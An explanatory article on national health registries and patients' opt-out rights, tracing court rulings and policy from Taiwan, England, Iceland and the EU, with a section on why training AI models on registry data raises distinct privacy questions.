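# Opt-out rights and the use of national health registries to train AI

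## National health registries, secondary use, consent and opt-out

A national health registry is a database of health or insurance records covering all or nearly all of a country's residents. Governments build these registries to treat patients and pay for care, but researchers, ministries and companies also want to use the records to check whether drugs are safe, plan hospital services and, more recently, train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Using health data for something other than the care or payment they were collected for is usually called secondary use. Registries often allow it without asking each patient. Since the late 1990s, patients, doctors and campaigners have contested that practice in parliaments and courts, and governments have responded with coded records, oversight committees and, in some countries, a right to opt out.

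### What a registry holds

Taiwan's single public health insurer began work in 1995, and doctors under contract to it must upload a claim for every visit. *Data resource profile* (Lin, Warren-Gash and colleagues, 2018) describes the research database that the government makes from those claims. It holds the sex, age, place of registration, coded diagnoses, prescriptions, operations and a list of tests ordered for each of some 23 million residents, but no doctors' notes. According to *Choosing real-world data for clinical and epidemiological research* (Lin, Chen and Wu, 2026), researchers can now link the claims to a companion database of laboratory results, but body weight, smoking and family history are still missing. The database grew out of billing, and an insurer doesn't need those details to pay a claim. South Korea and Japan have similar claims databases.

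In 2020 NHS Digital, then the data agency of England's National Health Service (NHS) and now part of NHS England, began collecting coded extracts from family doctors' practices for COVID-19 planning and research. The data form a single table with 23 variables and one row for each event, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading, according to *Understanding the GDPPR dataset* by UK LLC, a British research data service. *Linked electronic health records for research on a nationwide cohort* (Wood, Denholm and colleagues, 2021) reports about 4.9 billion rows on 54.4 million people, more than 96% of England's population.

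Coverage on that scale lets researchers find cases they would otherwise miss. Wood and colleagues joined people's GP records to their hospital and death records, a process called linkage, and found 98,721 people who had a first stroke or brief "mini-stroke" between January and October 2020. About 30% of these appeared only in GP records and 4% only in death records, so a study using only hospital data would have missed at least a third. Long follow-up matters as much, because studying a disease that takes twenty years to develop requires data of that length. The English hospital records go back to 1997 and the GP records to each person's earliest entry. In Taiwan, linkage within families let researchers show that close relatives of people with lupus, an autoimmune disease, have a higher risk of developing it.

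The records also have faults. The diagnoses in Taiwan's data are billing codes, and the few small studies that checked these codes against hospital records or disease registries generally confirmed more than 70% of them.

### The path of one record

Margaret Ellis, an invented patient, tells her GP in February 2021 that she is drinking too much. The GP types a note and picks a code for alcohol dependence from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The note and code stay in the practice's software. The practice is their data controller, meaning the body that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for it.

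Ellis could learn about secondary use and refuse it here. NHS England's *GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research* supplies practices with a statement for their websites, so she finds out if she reads it. She can object by registering a "Type 1" opt-out with the practice, which stops her GP record from leaving the practice for any purpose except her own care. About 1.3 million people had done so when Wood and colleagues described the data. Practices also have a choice, because the extract includes only those that accepted the offer to take part, and nearly all did. According to NHS England's *Transparency Notice GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research COVID-19*, the doctors' professional bodies had backed the collection in April 2020, partly to spare practices many separate requests.

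If Ellis has not made a Type 1 objection, software copies her coded GP entries to the national body, every fortnight at first and monthly since March 2024. It copies only codes on a published list, not the GP's typed note. The national body matches her to her NHS number, removes her name, address and exact date of birth, and replaces the number with a meaningless key, which it uses to join her GP records to her hospital, pharmacy and laboratory records. The Type 1 objection applies to the GP records. Hospitals send their records separately, and Wood and colleagues do not list the absence of an objection as a condition for those, although their linked study population excludes anyone missing from the GP table.

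A researcher then applies for access. An independent group advises on the request, the researcher's institution signs an agreement, and a board that includes lay members checks that each project fits the approvals. The researcher logs in to a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where approved users analyse data. Only checked results may leave it. In Wood and colleagues' account, nobody contacts Ellis at any of these stages. She could read a plain summary of each approved project on the research group's web page.

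Taiwan gave patients less choice but controlled researchers' access more strictly. In 2018, residents could not opt out of the database. Researchers had to travel to a government centre and could not bring even pen and paper, and staff blocked the export of any result based on fewer than three people.

### Four ways to settle whose decision it is

Opt-in consent means that researchers may use a person's data only if that person has agreed beforehand. It works for studies that recruit volunteers, such as the Taiwan Biobank with its 200,000 adults. For a registry, it would require contacting a whole population, and people who have died or moved away cannot answer. Two looser variants are broad consent, in which a person agrees to a field of research before its exact projects are known, and dynamic consent, in which the person decides on each project as it comes up.

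Under an opt-out, researchers may use a person's data unless that person has objected, and the person need not give a reason. The Type 1 objection works this way, as do the older British GP research databases. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* notes that in these databases, practices opt in and individuals opt out.

The right to object in European Union (EU) law is weaker than an opt-out. Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets a person object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The controller must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. For scientific research, it can also refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. The United Kingdom kept the same research rule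 after leaving the EU, in its own *Article 21 Right to object*.

How often a controller may refuse an objection is a matter of interpretation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed the question in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The controller must show that the task strictly needs the data, and must still weigh the objector's circumstances, such as a disease so rare that it identifies the patient even in coded records. The EDPB also treats the number of people in a study as relevant, since losing one person from a study of forty may ruin it. By that reasoning, a refusal is hard to justify in a registry of millions, at least while few people object.

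In the last arrangement, a statute permits the use and individuals have no choice. The question is then whether the use has an adequate statutory basis, meaning an act of parliament, and not only an agency's practice, that authorises the interference with privacy and sets its limits. Taiwan's database ran without individual choice until the country's Constitutional Court found the governing law inadequate in 2022.

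The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. For research, the main exceptions are the person's explicit consent and a national or EU law that contains safeguards, so research can proceed without consent where such a law allows it. The GDPR also forbids using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they were collected for, but it presumes that scientific research is compatible. A controller reusing data for research therefore does not have to test compatibility, but still needs a lawful basis.

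Much therefore depends on what counts as research. The EDPB proposes six signs, including a systematic method, ethical review, independent and qualified researchers, and results that others can check. Companies can qualify. One of the EDPB's examples is an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university and publishes the results, but a retailer mining its sales data for marketing does not qualify. Every research use also needs safeguards, starting with anonymous data if it is sufficient for the purpose and pseudonymised data if it is not.

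### Coded records and anonymous ones

Pseudonymised data have codes in place of names and identifying numbers, and someone holding separate information can link the codes back to a person. They remain personal data for anyone able to make that link. Data are anonymous if nobody can reasonably identify a person from them, and data protection law does not apply to anonymous data.

| | At the practice | In the coded extract |
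|---|---|---|
| Identity | Margaret Ellis, NHS number | Key 7QX41 |
| Born | 14 March 1974 | 1974 |
| Home | 3 Mill Lane | Code for a small area |
| 12 June 2011 | Birth of triplets | Birth of triplets |
| 4 September 2016 | Left leg amputated | Left leg amputated |
| 9 February 2021 | Alcohol dependence, with the GP's note | Alcohol dependence |

A former neighbour who remembers the triplets and the accident would recognise this row and then learn about the drinking. The right-hand column contains no names, but its dates make the patient identifiable. Researchers need those dates. Lin, Chen and Wu point out that Taiwan's database keeps the original dates of service so that studies can follow events in order. *Eleven key measures for monitoring general practice clinical activity during COVID-19*, a study of 48 million English adults, withheld its coded records because someone might re-identify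 the patients. An anonymous version of Ellis's row would be something like a regional count of women in their forties with alcohol dependence.

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a consultation draft, follow a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on this point. In their example, a hospital sends an independent research institute patient-record extracts that do not by themselves identify anyone. The hospital can still identify the patients. If the institute cannot do so by any means it is reasonably likely to use, the file is personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the institute. This holds only if the institute decides for itself what to do with the data; a contractor working on the hospital's instructions must treat them as personal. Under the same judgment, a body that collects personal data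 directly from people must still tell them who will receive the data, even if the recipient could never identify them.

The EDPB offers three tests for an anonymous dataset: nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to other data about the person, or infer things about the person from it. Ellis's row clearly fails the first test. This does not prove that the dataset is not anonymous, but the holder must then examine whether someone could actually single her out.

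These definitions are under negotiation. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Talks with the European Parliament come next.

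### Why a model is different from a statistic

The safeguards described so far suit aggregate statistics. When Wood and colleagues report 98,721 strokes, one patient changes the figure by one at most, and a member of staff can confirm that it exposes nobody. Software that trains an AI model passes through the records many times and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the records well. People can copy, sell or adapt the finished model, and query it on subjects that nobody had in mind when a committee approved the project. The model may also keep traces of particular patients, a problem known as memorisation. A rule against results drawn from fewer than three people is of little use to an official checking a file of several million weights. If Ellis opts out next year, the registry can leave her out of the next extract, but a model trained last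 year stays as it was unless its owner retrains it or applies machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen records without full retraining. A risk formula with a dozen coefficients is also a model, and researchers have published those for decades, but a large model can hold more information and is harder to inspect.

### Three positions

Disputes over registries keep returning to the same three positions, and each has a real difficulty.

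Some people hold that the individual is owed a choice. Patients tell doctors things in order to get treatment, and on this view it wrongs them to use the information for something else without asking, even if no harm follows and nobody ever recognises them. Campaigners in Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported, argued that access without consent breached privacy and the principle of information self-determination, which holds that people should control how others use information about them. The usual reply is that opt-outs bias the data. Taiwan's health ministry said that letting people withdraw would skew the samples and damage studies that serve the public. In a heading in its 2021 advice to patients, NHS Digital likewise warned that the data become less useful if many people opt out. *Collecting GP data* (2021), by the campaign group medConfidential, replied to that advice line by line. The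 argument from bias is about consequences, so someone who thinks of choice as a right can accept it fully and still want to be asked.

Others hold that strong de-identification makes individual choice unnecessary. If nobody can connect a record to Ellis, her privacy is intact, and letting her opt out would disadvantage future patients without protecting her. The GDPR lends this view some support by leaving anonymous data outside its scope. But the best registry research follows one person through time and across sources, and the EDPB itself gives such research as a case where anonymous data may not be enough. The long, linked, dated history that makes a registry valuable also makes Ellis recognisable. Defenders answer that a locked environment and penalties for snooping matter more than what each record contains. This is a fair answer if the dataset stays in that environment, but a weaker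 one if a model trained on it is taken out.

The remaining position is that law and oversight justify the use, and that the opt-out is an added safeguard, a concession to people who object. A parliament weighs the benefits, sets the permitted purposes and creates a body to check applications. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation of 2025, follows this model. Raj (2026), in *Understanding the European Health Data Space*, compares its access bodies to a library administration that issues permits and its secure environments to a supervised reading room. The EDPB lists an unconditional right to object among the safeguards that research may need, and names the Health Data Space as a law that contains one.

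An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and a notice on a GP surgery's website is a weak way to inform 54 million people. Supporters of secondary use also disagree about whether research can withstand the loss of data from an opt-out. In England, the 1.3 million people who have objected are little more than 2% of those registered with a GP, which is somewhat reassuring, but objections could still leave a large gap in the data for one district or ethnic group.

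## 1998 to 2003: early rulings in England and Iceland

In December 1999 the English Court of Appeal held that pharmacists could sell prescription data without asking patients, as long as nobody could identify the patients. In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court allowed a teenager to keep her dead father's records out of a planned coded database of the whole population. It found that the law did not adequately protect people from being identified.

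### The prescription scheme

In 1997 the company Source Informatics began selling drug manufacturers information about what individual GPs prescribed, to help them aim their marketing at particular doctors. When pharmacists filled a prescription, they typed the GP's name, the patient's name, the date, the product and the quantity into the pharmacy's database, and software from Source Informatics copied everything except the patient's identity. Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence*, a law firm's summary of the case, reports payments of £150 a year to each pharmacist and £15 to a charity of the GP's choice.

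The Department of Health had advised health authorities in July 1997 that doctors and pharmacists who joined such a scheme would breach their patients' confidence. The Independent reported that GPs then refused to take part. The company asked the High Court to declare the advice wrong in law.

Dunkel (2001), in *Medical Privacy Rights in Anonymous Data*, sets out the test that both courts applied. The information must be confidential, the person who received it must have had a duty to keep it confidential, and that person must have used it without authority and to the patient's detriment. The Department argued that a patient hands over a prescription only to get the medicine, so any other use needs the patient's consent, whether or not a name is attached. It also feared that better-targeted marketing would raise the health service's drugs bill.

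Source Informatics replied that the process had two stages. The pharmacist first removed the patient's identity, which ended the information's confidentiality, and then passed it on. In May 1999 Mr Justice Latham rejected this division and ruled for the Department. He found it harder to decide whether patients suffered any detriment, since a patient whom nobody can identify loses little privacy in the ordinary sense. He accepted that most patients would not mind, but some would find any use without consent unconscionable, and the public would suffer if they avoided doctors as a result. He left room for medical research, to which patients might have implicitly agreed. Source Informatics had not argued that its sales benefited the public.

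The judgment alarmed people well beyond the drug industry. Some pharmacy chains stopped collecting prescription data from their branches. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, postponed guidance that would have let them rely on waiting-room posters and leaflets as a basis for research and audit. The General Medical Council, the Medical Research Council and the trade bodies for drug makers and pharmacists supported the company's appeal (Richards, 2000, *Court sanctions use of anonymised patient data*).

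### Why the Court of Appeal found no breach

The appeal judges called the Department's arguments "not merely unconvincing but wholly unreal". CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000) summarises their reasoning. The law of confidence, in a case like this, exists to protect the patient's privacy. Patients do not own the prescription form or the information on it, so they have no right to control how others use it as long as their privacy is safe. The test of what a pharmacist may do is whether it would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. The judges thought that selling anonymised data for marketing should not trouble one.

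Dunkel objects that this test depends on what a pharmacist would feel and makes the patient's own view irrelevant, even though the patient confided the information. Dunkel defines privacy as control over information about oneself, which removing a name does not restore. Dunkel adds that anonymity cannot prevent figures on HIV or alcoholism from stigmatising a whole ethnic group. The court's premise rules out these objections, because if the law protects only the patient's identity, a use that conceals it cannot breach the duty.

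The facts made the case easier to decide. Source Informatics received the doctor, date, product and quantity for each prescription. None of these linked one prescription to the next, so the company could not follow a patient over time, and it sold the data to drug manufacturers only in aggregated form. Margaret Ellis, the invented patient in the last section, could be recognised from her triplets and her amputation because a single key linked the events in her record. The court assumed that the pharmacists' data were anonymous and did not need to consider how anonymous a linked lifetime record would be.

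The judges declined to consider whether targeted marketing harmed the public by adding to the drugs bill. They also said they might take a different approach if the company, rather than the pharmacist, removed the patients' identities. That reservation matters for registries because the national body may receive identifiable records and code them itself, as NHS England does with GP data. However, the court indicated that strictly controlled audits of identifiable records would be acceptable.

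The largest gap in the ruling was data protection law. The case concerned the judge-made duty of confidence, and Parliament's act implementing the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive had not yet come into force. The judges still commented that the directive would probably make no difference, since it did not apply to anonymous data and so should not apply to anonymising data. The Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, soon took another view. *Processing Anonymous Data*, an article by two solicitors for the Society for Computers and Law, quotes her guidance that anonymising personal data is itself processing and must comply with the act. If the data controller keeps the original file, the stripped copy remains personal data in its hands, even if it never intends to match the two. The solicitors concluded that under this guidance the pharmacists' part in the scheme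 would be unlawful unless patients consented or another legal ground or exemption applied. A pharmacist could therefore break data protection law without breaching any patient's confidence. Later courts have had to decide when coded data count as personal.

The Department never got a higher court to review the ruling. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the health minister Gisela Stuart said in January 2000 that she had arranged a petition to the House of Lords, then the highest court. She told a member of parliament in April, also according to Hansard, that effectively anonymised data were no longer confidential and that the government had no plans to legislate. By July she had withdrawn the petition because, she said in an answer reported in Hansard, it "would not be in the public interest to pursue this litigation further".

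### Iceland's plan for everyone

Iceland had kept health data on its population since the eighteenth century. Between 1930 and 1966 its health directorate published people's initials, birth dates and diagnoses, according to *Iceland's Research Resources* (2004), a National Institutes of Health report. In 1997 Kári Stefánsson, a neurologist and co-founder of deCODE Genetics, proposed putting the records of some 280,000 people into one database. A bill followed in March 1998, and its first version did not let patients opt out.

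Iceland's parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act, which by then included an opt-out, on 17 December 1998. Hospitals and self-employed practitioners could agree to supply data from their patients' records to a single licensed operator without asking the patients. This arrangement is often called presumed consent because silence counts as agreement. Patients could notify the Director General of Public Health at any time that some or all of their information, even a single item, should stay out, and the authorities had to comply. But the Act gave patients no right to remove information already in the database. Data entry could begin six months after the Act passed, so opponents urged people to decide before 17 June 1999, warning that anyone who opted out later could stop only future transfers.

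The licence could last up to twelve years, and its holder could use the data for profit. The database had to remain in Iceland. In January 2000 the health minister awarded the licence to deCODE's Icelandic company, Íslensk erfðagreining, and on the same day issued a regulation with more detailed rules.

The government presented the project as a way to improve health and health services, and the state stood to gain from the terms. The company would pay for standardising hospital records and for supervision, and would give the ministry free statistics for planning. When the licence ran out, the state would receive the software and the right to run the database. Iceland also seemed unusually suited to such a project. Gudmundsdóttir and Nordal, in *Iceland*, mention its long and careful health records, homogeneous population and public willingness to take part in research.

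The government responded to privacy concerns by saying the data would not identify anybody. Staff at each hospital would code patients' identity numbers by a method that no key can reverse, and the data protection authority would code them again. The National Institutes of Health describe three rounds of coding. The database would exclude doctors' notes. Researchers would pay deCODE to answer their questions and would receive only aggregated answers covering at least ten people, and an ethics board would vet the uses. Working from a description of these plans, the American office that oversees research ethics concluded that a scientist using the database would not be doing research on human subjects.

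Doctors and campaigners, including the pressure group Mannvernd, objected that the law took patients' records without informed consent and gave one company a monopoly. They also argued that the coding method was itself a key to patients' identities. To follow a patient over the years, the system has to turn the same identity number into the same code each time. Anyone able to use the method could therefore run the national register of residents, which lists every name and number, through it and produce a table matching people to their codes. A second secret code held by the authority would make this attack harder, because the attacker would need that code too.

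### A daughter's objection

Guðmundur Ingólfsson died in August 1991, before anyone had proposed the database. In February 2000, the guardian of his daughter, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, who was born in 1985, asked that his medical records and any genetic or family information about him be kept out of it. The Medical Director of Health refused a year later. The Act gave relatives no such right, and according to the commentary on the bill, people should not be able to opt out on behalf of dead parents. She sued and lost in the District Court. Five judges of the Icelandic Supreme Court ruled in her favor on 27 November 2003, according to the full English translation of *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003).

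The court agreed with the state on one point. Under Icelandic law a person's rights end at death unless a statute provides otherwise, and the Act let only patients opt out, so the daughter could not use her father's right for him. But she also argued that she had an interest of her own, because someone could infer from his records hereditary characteristics she might share. The state offered no expert evidence against this, and the court accepted it. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, shows how strong such an inference can be. If a father's record contains that diagnosis, each of his children has a one in two chance of carrying the gene. Anyone who reads the record and knows the family learns of this risk, which the children may not know about themselves.

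That gave her the right to bring the case, but the court still had to decide whether her privacy was at risk. Article 71 of the constitution guarantees protection of privacy, and the judges had no doubt that it covered medical records, which in Iceland include details of drinking, family life and social circumstances as well as illness. They held that a law could let a private company receive records without consent, but only if parliament ensured "to the furthest extent" that nobody could trace the information to particular people.

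The attack on the coding failed. The District Court, sitting with an expert assessor, had found that one-way coding could make the codes virtually impossible to read, and nobody had successfully challenged that finding. The Supreme Court was concerned about the information that would not be coded. An annex to deCODE's licence implied that the operator would code the identity number and leave out names and precise addresses. That left age, municipality, marital status, education, profession and the disease itself. The Act did not keep any of these out of the database, and in the court's view they could be enough to identify a person, sometimes even singly, which is plausible in a country of 280,000 people.

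The judges then looked for protection elsewhere in the Act and the rules made under it, and found gaps at each stage:

| Gap in the statute | What stood in its place |
|---|---|
| Which details to code or leave out | An annex to the licence, which covered number, name and precise address |
| Which questions users could ask | Committees to approve and monitor queries, with no definition of the permitted kinds |
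| What an answer could contain | A general ban on giving information about individuals, and the state's assurance in court that answers would be statistical |
| What links to family trees and genetic data could reveal | Methods for the company to develop and the data protection authority to approve |

The state had appointed a monitoring committee, an ethics committee and a data protection authority to provide supervision, and the minister could add conditions to the licence. The court held that none of this could replace rules in the statute. The committees had no definite legal standards to apply, and officials could change the conditions at any time within the Act's vague limits. The ten-person minimum in the American report, for example, may have been a sensible rule, but parliament had not enacted it.

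The court recognised her right to block the transfer because the Act did not adequately secure its own aim of keeping people unidentifiable, and neither granted nor excluded an opt-out for someone in her position. Persónuvernd's *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, a summary by the Icelandic data protection authority, treats this as a finding that the Act fell short of the constitution. The order was narrower. It reversed one refusal, recognised her right, awarded her costs and left the Act in force.

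### What became of the database

deCODE never built it. During the case the Supreme Court learned that compilation had not begun and that there was some doubt whether it ever would, nearly four years after the licence. In June 2004 the National Institutes of Health still described the company as working with the regulator on security plans. The delay came before the judgment, so the ruling cannot be the whole reason for the failure.

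By then the company was also getting data from about 80,000 Icelanders, more than a quarter of the population, who had agreed to let it study their health, genes and families. By 2015 it had genetic data on over 104,000 people, according to *Sequence variants from whole genome sequencing a large group of Icelanders*, and the participants or their guardians had given informed consent. A company can evidently recruit a large part of a small country by asking, but this doesn't show that asking would work for a population of 50 million, or for research that needs the people who never answer.

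### Relatives, inference and models

The Icelandic ruling concerned what someone could infer about a living woman from another person's file. Predictive models also make inferences about people, but the ruling applies poorly to most of them. Suppose a model trained on Iceland's hospital records estimates Guðmundsdóttir's risk of heart disease from her age, blood pressure and prescriptions. It relies on patterns found across a great many patients, so removing her father's record would barely change the estimate, and the right she won would give her almost no protection. If the inference itself were the intrusion, she would need a veto over the records of strangers, everyone else would need the same veto over hers, and nobody could run a registry. The court's reasoning does not extend that far, because it depended on a specific link between two people.

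The Icelandic court's reasoning fits better when the software uses links between relatives. Some registries record these links, as Taiwan's did for the research on lupus, and a model trained on them could use a father's diagnosis when assessing his daughter. A model that had memorised an unusual family history would raise the same worry. deCODE's own work is an even closer match. *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation* (2026) describes how the company combined volunteers' genetic data with family trees reaching back to the late 1600s to estimate the genes of close relatives who had never agreed to take part.

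A volunteer with two copies of a rare variant almost certainly inherited one from each parent. If the variant makes up 1% of copies of that gene in the population, each parent has about a 99% chance of carrying only one copy and a 1% chance of carrying two. Researchers can then include the parent's illnesses in a study, weighting each possibility by its probability, without taking the parent's blood.

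deCODE wanted to link its estimates to hospital records. The data protection authority refused to allow that without the relatives' informed consent. The company came back with a method that worked out the estimates during each analysis and did not store them, and the authority allowed it. Critics still worry that someone could identify the relatives. The compromise stops a permanent genetic file on a non-participant from coming into existence, which is a real protection against leaks and later misuse. But the volunteers' data and the family trees remain, and whoever holds them can repeat the calculation. A trained model is in much the same position, since it may contain no entry for a particular daughter and still produce an estimate about her whenever someone supplies the right details.

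A relative outside Iceland could not automatically rely on the judgment. *Ethical aspects of sudden cardiac arrest research using observational data*, in discussing patients who die before anyone can ask for their consent, points out that the GDPR does not cover the dead, though EU countries may make their own rules. The Icelandic claim succeeded because the daughter was alive, the information also concerned her, and the statute neither granted nor denied her a right to object. A court would face a different case if parliament had expressly denied relatives an opt-out and written the missing safeguards into the law.

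## 2013 to 2021: family doctors' records in England and Denmark

Between 2013 and 2021 the English health service twice announced plans to copy family doctors' records into a national database, but both times it stopped before the collection began. Denmark did build such a database, but in November 2014 its health minister conceded that most of the collection was illegal. No court forced any of these outcomes. English law already allowed the collection, but the health service could not reliably carry out patients' refusals, and doctors and campaigners publicized this. In Denmark the software that collected the records copied far more than the health authorities had approved.

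### care.data

The first English scheme, care.data, would have collected records from GP practices and linked them to Hospital Episode Statistics, the national file on hospital treatment. The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), later renamed NHS Digital, would have held the linked data. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed it to require practices to hand over records without asking patients. The opt-out came from concessions that the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, made in 2013, so it was easier to withdraw than a statutory right.

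NHS England explained the scheme to households in a leaflet. medConfidential later cited the leaflet and a debate in Parliament as evidence that the government had promised people a way to keep their hospital records out of use as well. Digital Health News' *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* describes two objections. Patients could register a Type 1 objection with their GP practice. The Type 2 objection was supposed to stop HSCIC from passing on identifiable information it already held from any part of the health service.

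NHS England paused the scheme in February 2014. Tim Kelsey, its director for patients and information, accepted that people needed more time to learn about the scheme and their right to object. Kelsey (2014), in *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing*, also argued that patients and doctors understood its purpose of finding out which treatments work and keeping standards of care high. The research argument was good, since hospital records alone miss many cases, as Wood and colleagues later found with strokes.

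Many critics accepted that case but distrusted the people who would run the database. HSCIC and its predecessor had supplied hospital records for commercial use, and medConfidential (2016) lists among the recipients "information intermediaries" that served private customers as well as the NHS. A review of those earlier releases found lapses in the strict arrangements meant to prevent misuse. The blog Information Rights and Wrongs pointed out that officials, including Kelsey, had previously given clear assurances on the subject.

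By January 2015, patients had been registering objections for about a year, but NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) stated that the opt-out was "not currently live". It also stated that NHS England had not yet collected any GP data and would first test the scheme in four regions.

### Objections that nobody carried out

Suppose Margaret Ellis, the invented patient, had registered both objections in February 2014. Her practice could act on the first itself by leaving her out of any extract. The second was an instruction to HSCIC, but it was stored as a code in the practice's software, where HSCIC could not see it. HSCIC could not collect these codes without a formal direction, which it did not receive until April 2016. Until then, it could keep releasing information about her hospital treatment despite her objection.

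HSCIC told members of parliament that it lacked the resources or processes for "such a significant level of objections", according to HuffPost UK's *NHS Data Passed On 'Against Wishes'* (2015), which put the number at up to 700,000. People had objected because of care.data, which never took any GP records. HSCIC's failure to act on their objections instead affected their hospital records, which it was already sharing.

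The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) dealt with this through an undertaking, a signed promise to put things right. ICO's *Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC)* (2016) records that patients had been offered an opt-out that was not then implemented. HSCIC agreed to build a working system and tell the people affected. Digital Health News reported that the failure had lasted from January 2014 to 29 April 2016. After a check by its auditors, the ICO announced in its *Statement on NHS Digital (formerly HSCIC) follow-up report* (2017) that the agency had made the required changes, apart from a small amount of work. The ICO took no further action (Think Digital Partners, 2017). The undertaking produced a working opt-out over two years late, and the data released in the meantime could not be recalled.

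medConfidential did not think the new system kept the promise either. In April 2016 it had written to HSCIC, and the agency's reply, HSCIC (2016), took up the question of whether objections would apply to "pseudonymised" or "de-identified" data. The campaigners concluded later that year that objectors' records were still going out as part of the hospital statistics and would continue to do so. NHS Digital insisted that it was respecting the objections consistently. Both could be right, because Type 2 promised to hold back identifiable information and the two sides disagreed about whether a coded hospital history was identifiable.

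Meanwhile, Dame Fiona Caldicott, who as National Data Guardian advised independently on patient confidentiality, reviewed the subject for the government. NHS England closed care.data on 6 July 2016, the day her review appeared (Digital Health News, *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review*, 2016). The government said it remained committed to sharing data. In her foreword (National Data Guardian, 2016), Caldicott described the new model as a clear account of when patients have a choice. The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* read the model as a retreat from Hunt's concessions, because practices would be able to send GP records to HSCIC without consent, and opt-outs would not apply to collections required by law, such as the hospital statistics. On that reading, closing care.data was the easiest way to drop the promises attached to it.

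### The National Data Opt-out and its exemptions

The National Data Opt-out replaced Type 2 on 25 May 2018. Patients answer one question, which covers all uses of their data beyond individual care, according to NHS Digital's *Setting an opt-out*. A central system stores the answer under the patient's NHS number, and NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* says it stays there after the patient's death. The national body therefore no longer had to fetch objections from thousands of practices, which had been the problem in 2014. Health organisations originally had until March 2020 to comply, but the government extended the deadline to 31 July 2022, so for its first four years the opt-out did not bind everyone who held patients' records.

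| | Type 1 | Type 2 (until May 2018) | National Data Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the patient's choice is stored | GP practice | GP practice, though HSCIC had to act on it | Central NHS system |
| What it restricts | Any information leaving the practice, except for the patient's care | Identifiable information leaving HSCIC | Confidential information used for research and planning |
| Does it cover coded records? | Yes | Disputed | Not if they count as anonymised |

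The national data opt-out has wide exemptions. An organisation that wants to share data must first ask whether the information is confidential, and then how it will satisfy the duty of confidence. NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out* explains that the opt-out does not apply to a study the patient has explicitly consented to, so somebody who has opted out can still join a clinical trial. The opt-out normally does apply if the organisation relies on section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which permits sharing without consent in specific circumstances. It does not apply where the law requires the disclosure.

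The legal route can therefore determine whether the opt-out applies, even when the data and the patient's wishes stay the same. For example, the opt-out no longer covers the National Disease Registration Service, which keeps England's cancer records, because the service now operates under directions given to NHS Digital, according to a note added to NHS Digital's *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document* (2020).

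The largest exemption is for anonymised data. NHS Digital says it does not apply the opt-out to anonymised information, and its *Policy considerations for specific organisations or purposes* uses the ICO's code of practice as the standard for anonymising. As in the Source Informatics ruling, information that identifies nobody is not confidential, so the opt-out does not cover it.

Totals plainly count as anonymised, but files with a line for each patient are harder to classify. NHS Digital's *Applying the national data opt-out* warns that an organisation releasing two related files, one anonymised and one containing patients' identifiers, could expose people if the same identifier appears in both. The warning would make no sense if anonymised files contained only totals, so under this policy a file can count as anonymised and still hold a separate entry that someone could match to a person.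 Ellis could opt out on her phone and still be in a research dataset if its holder judged the coding and controls good enough. She would have no say in that judgment and would probably never hear of it. The same issue returned in 2025 with the AI model Foresight.

### The 2021 collection

On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital sent practices formal notice of a new scheme, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which would give planners and researchers faster access to pseudonymised GP records. It would start on 1 July, so patients had seven weeks to find out about it. Patients who wanted to keep their records inside the practice had to register a Type 1 objection with their GP, because the National Data Opt-out would not stop the transfer.

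Matt Westmore, who led the Health Research Authority, and Tony Calland, whose group advises on the use of confidential data without consent, strongly supported the collection in *An open letter* (Westmore and Calland, 2021). They wrote that using data for research and better services saves lives. As recent evidence, NHS Digital could point to the use of patient data in rolling out vaccines and identifying those most at risk from COVID-19. Westmore and Calland also welcomed a postponement.

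The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had lobbied jointly for a delay, and on 8 June the government moved the start to 1 September. In *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (2021), the two bodies called the delay the minimum the profession wanted and listed matters to settle before any collection. Campaigners warned that private firms would get access to sensitive records, and The Canary (2021) reported a legal case seeking an injunction and meaningful consent from patients.

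On 19 July the health minister Jo Churchill told every practice in a letter, *GP Data for Planning and Research* (Churchill, 2021), that the government had dropped the September date as well. It set no new date. NCPC Alliance's notice for patients, *General Practice Data for Planning and Research update 21/07/21* (2021), lists the conditions for starting. Patients must be able to have their data deleted if they opt out after the upload, staff must clear the backlog of opt-outs, and NHS Digital must have a secure environment in which researchers can work.

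As in 2014, more patients objected than the system could handle, and the backlog shows how quickly they had responded. The deletion condition revealed another weakness, since the Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that the technical means of deleting uploaded records still had to be created. Under the timetable announced in May, a patient who heard about the scheme in August would have been too late to get existing records out, as Icelanders were after June 1999. The department said that with deletion in place the dataset would always reflect patients' current preferences, but deleting records would not change a model already trained on them.

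Researchers could still get GP data after the postponement because the separate COVID-19 collection continued. The two schemes took similar coded records from the same practices, which suggests that people objected less to the data flow than to the postponed scheme's open-ended purposes and haste. The pandemic had probably also made people more willing to share their records.

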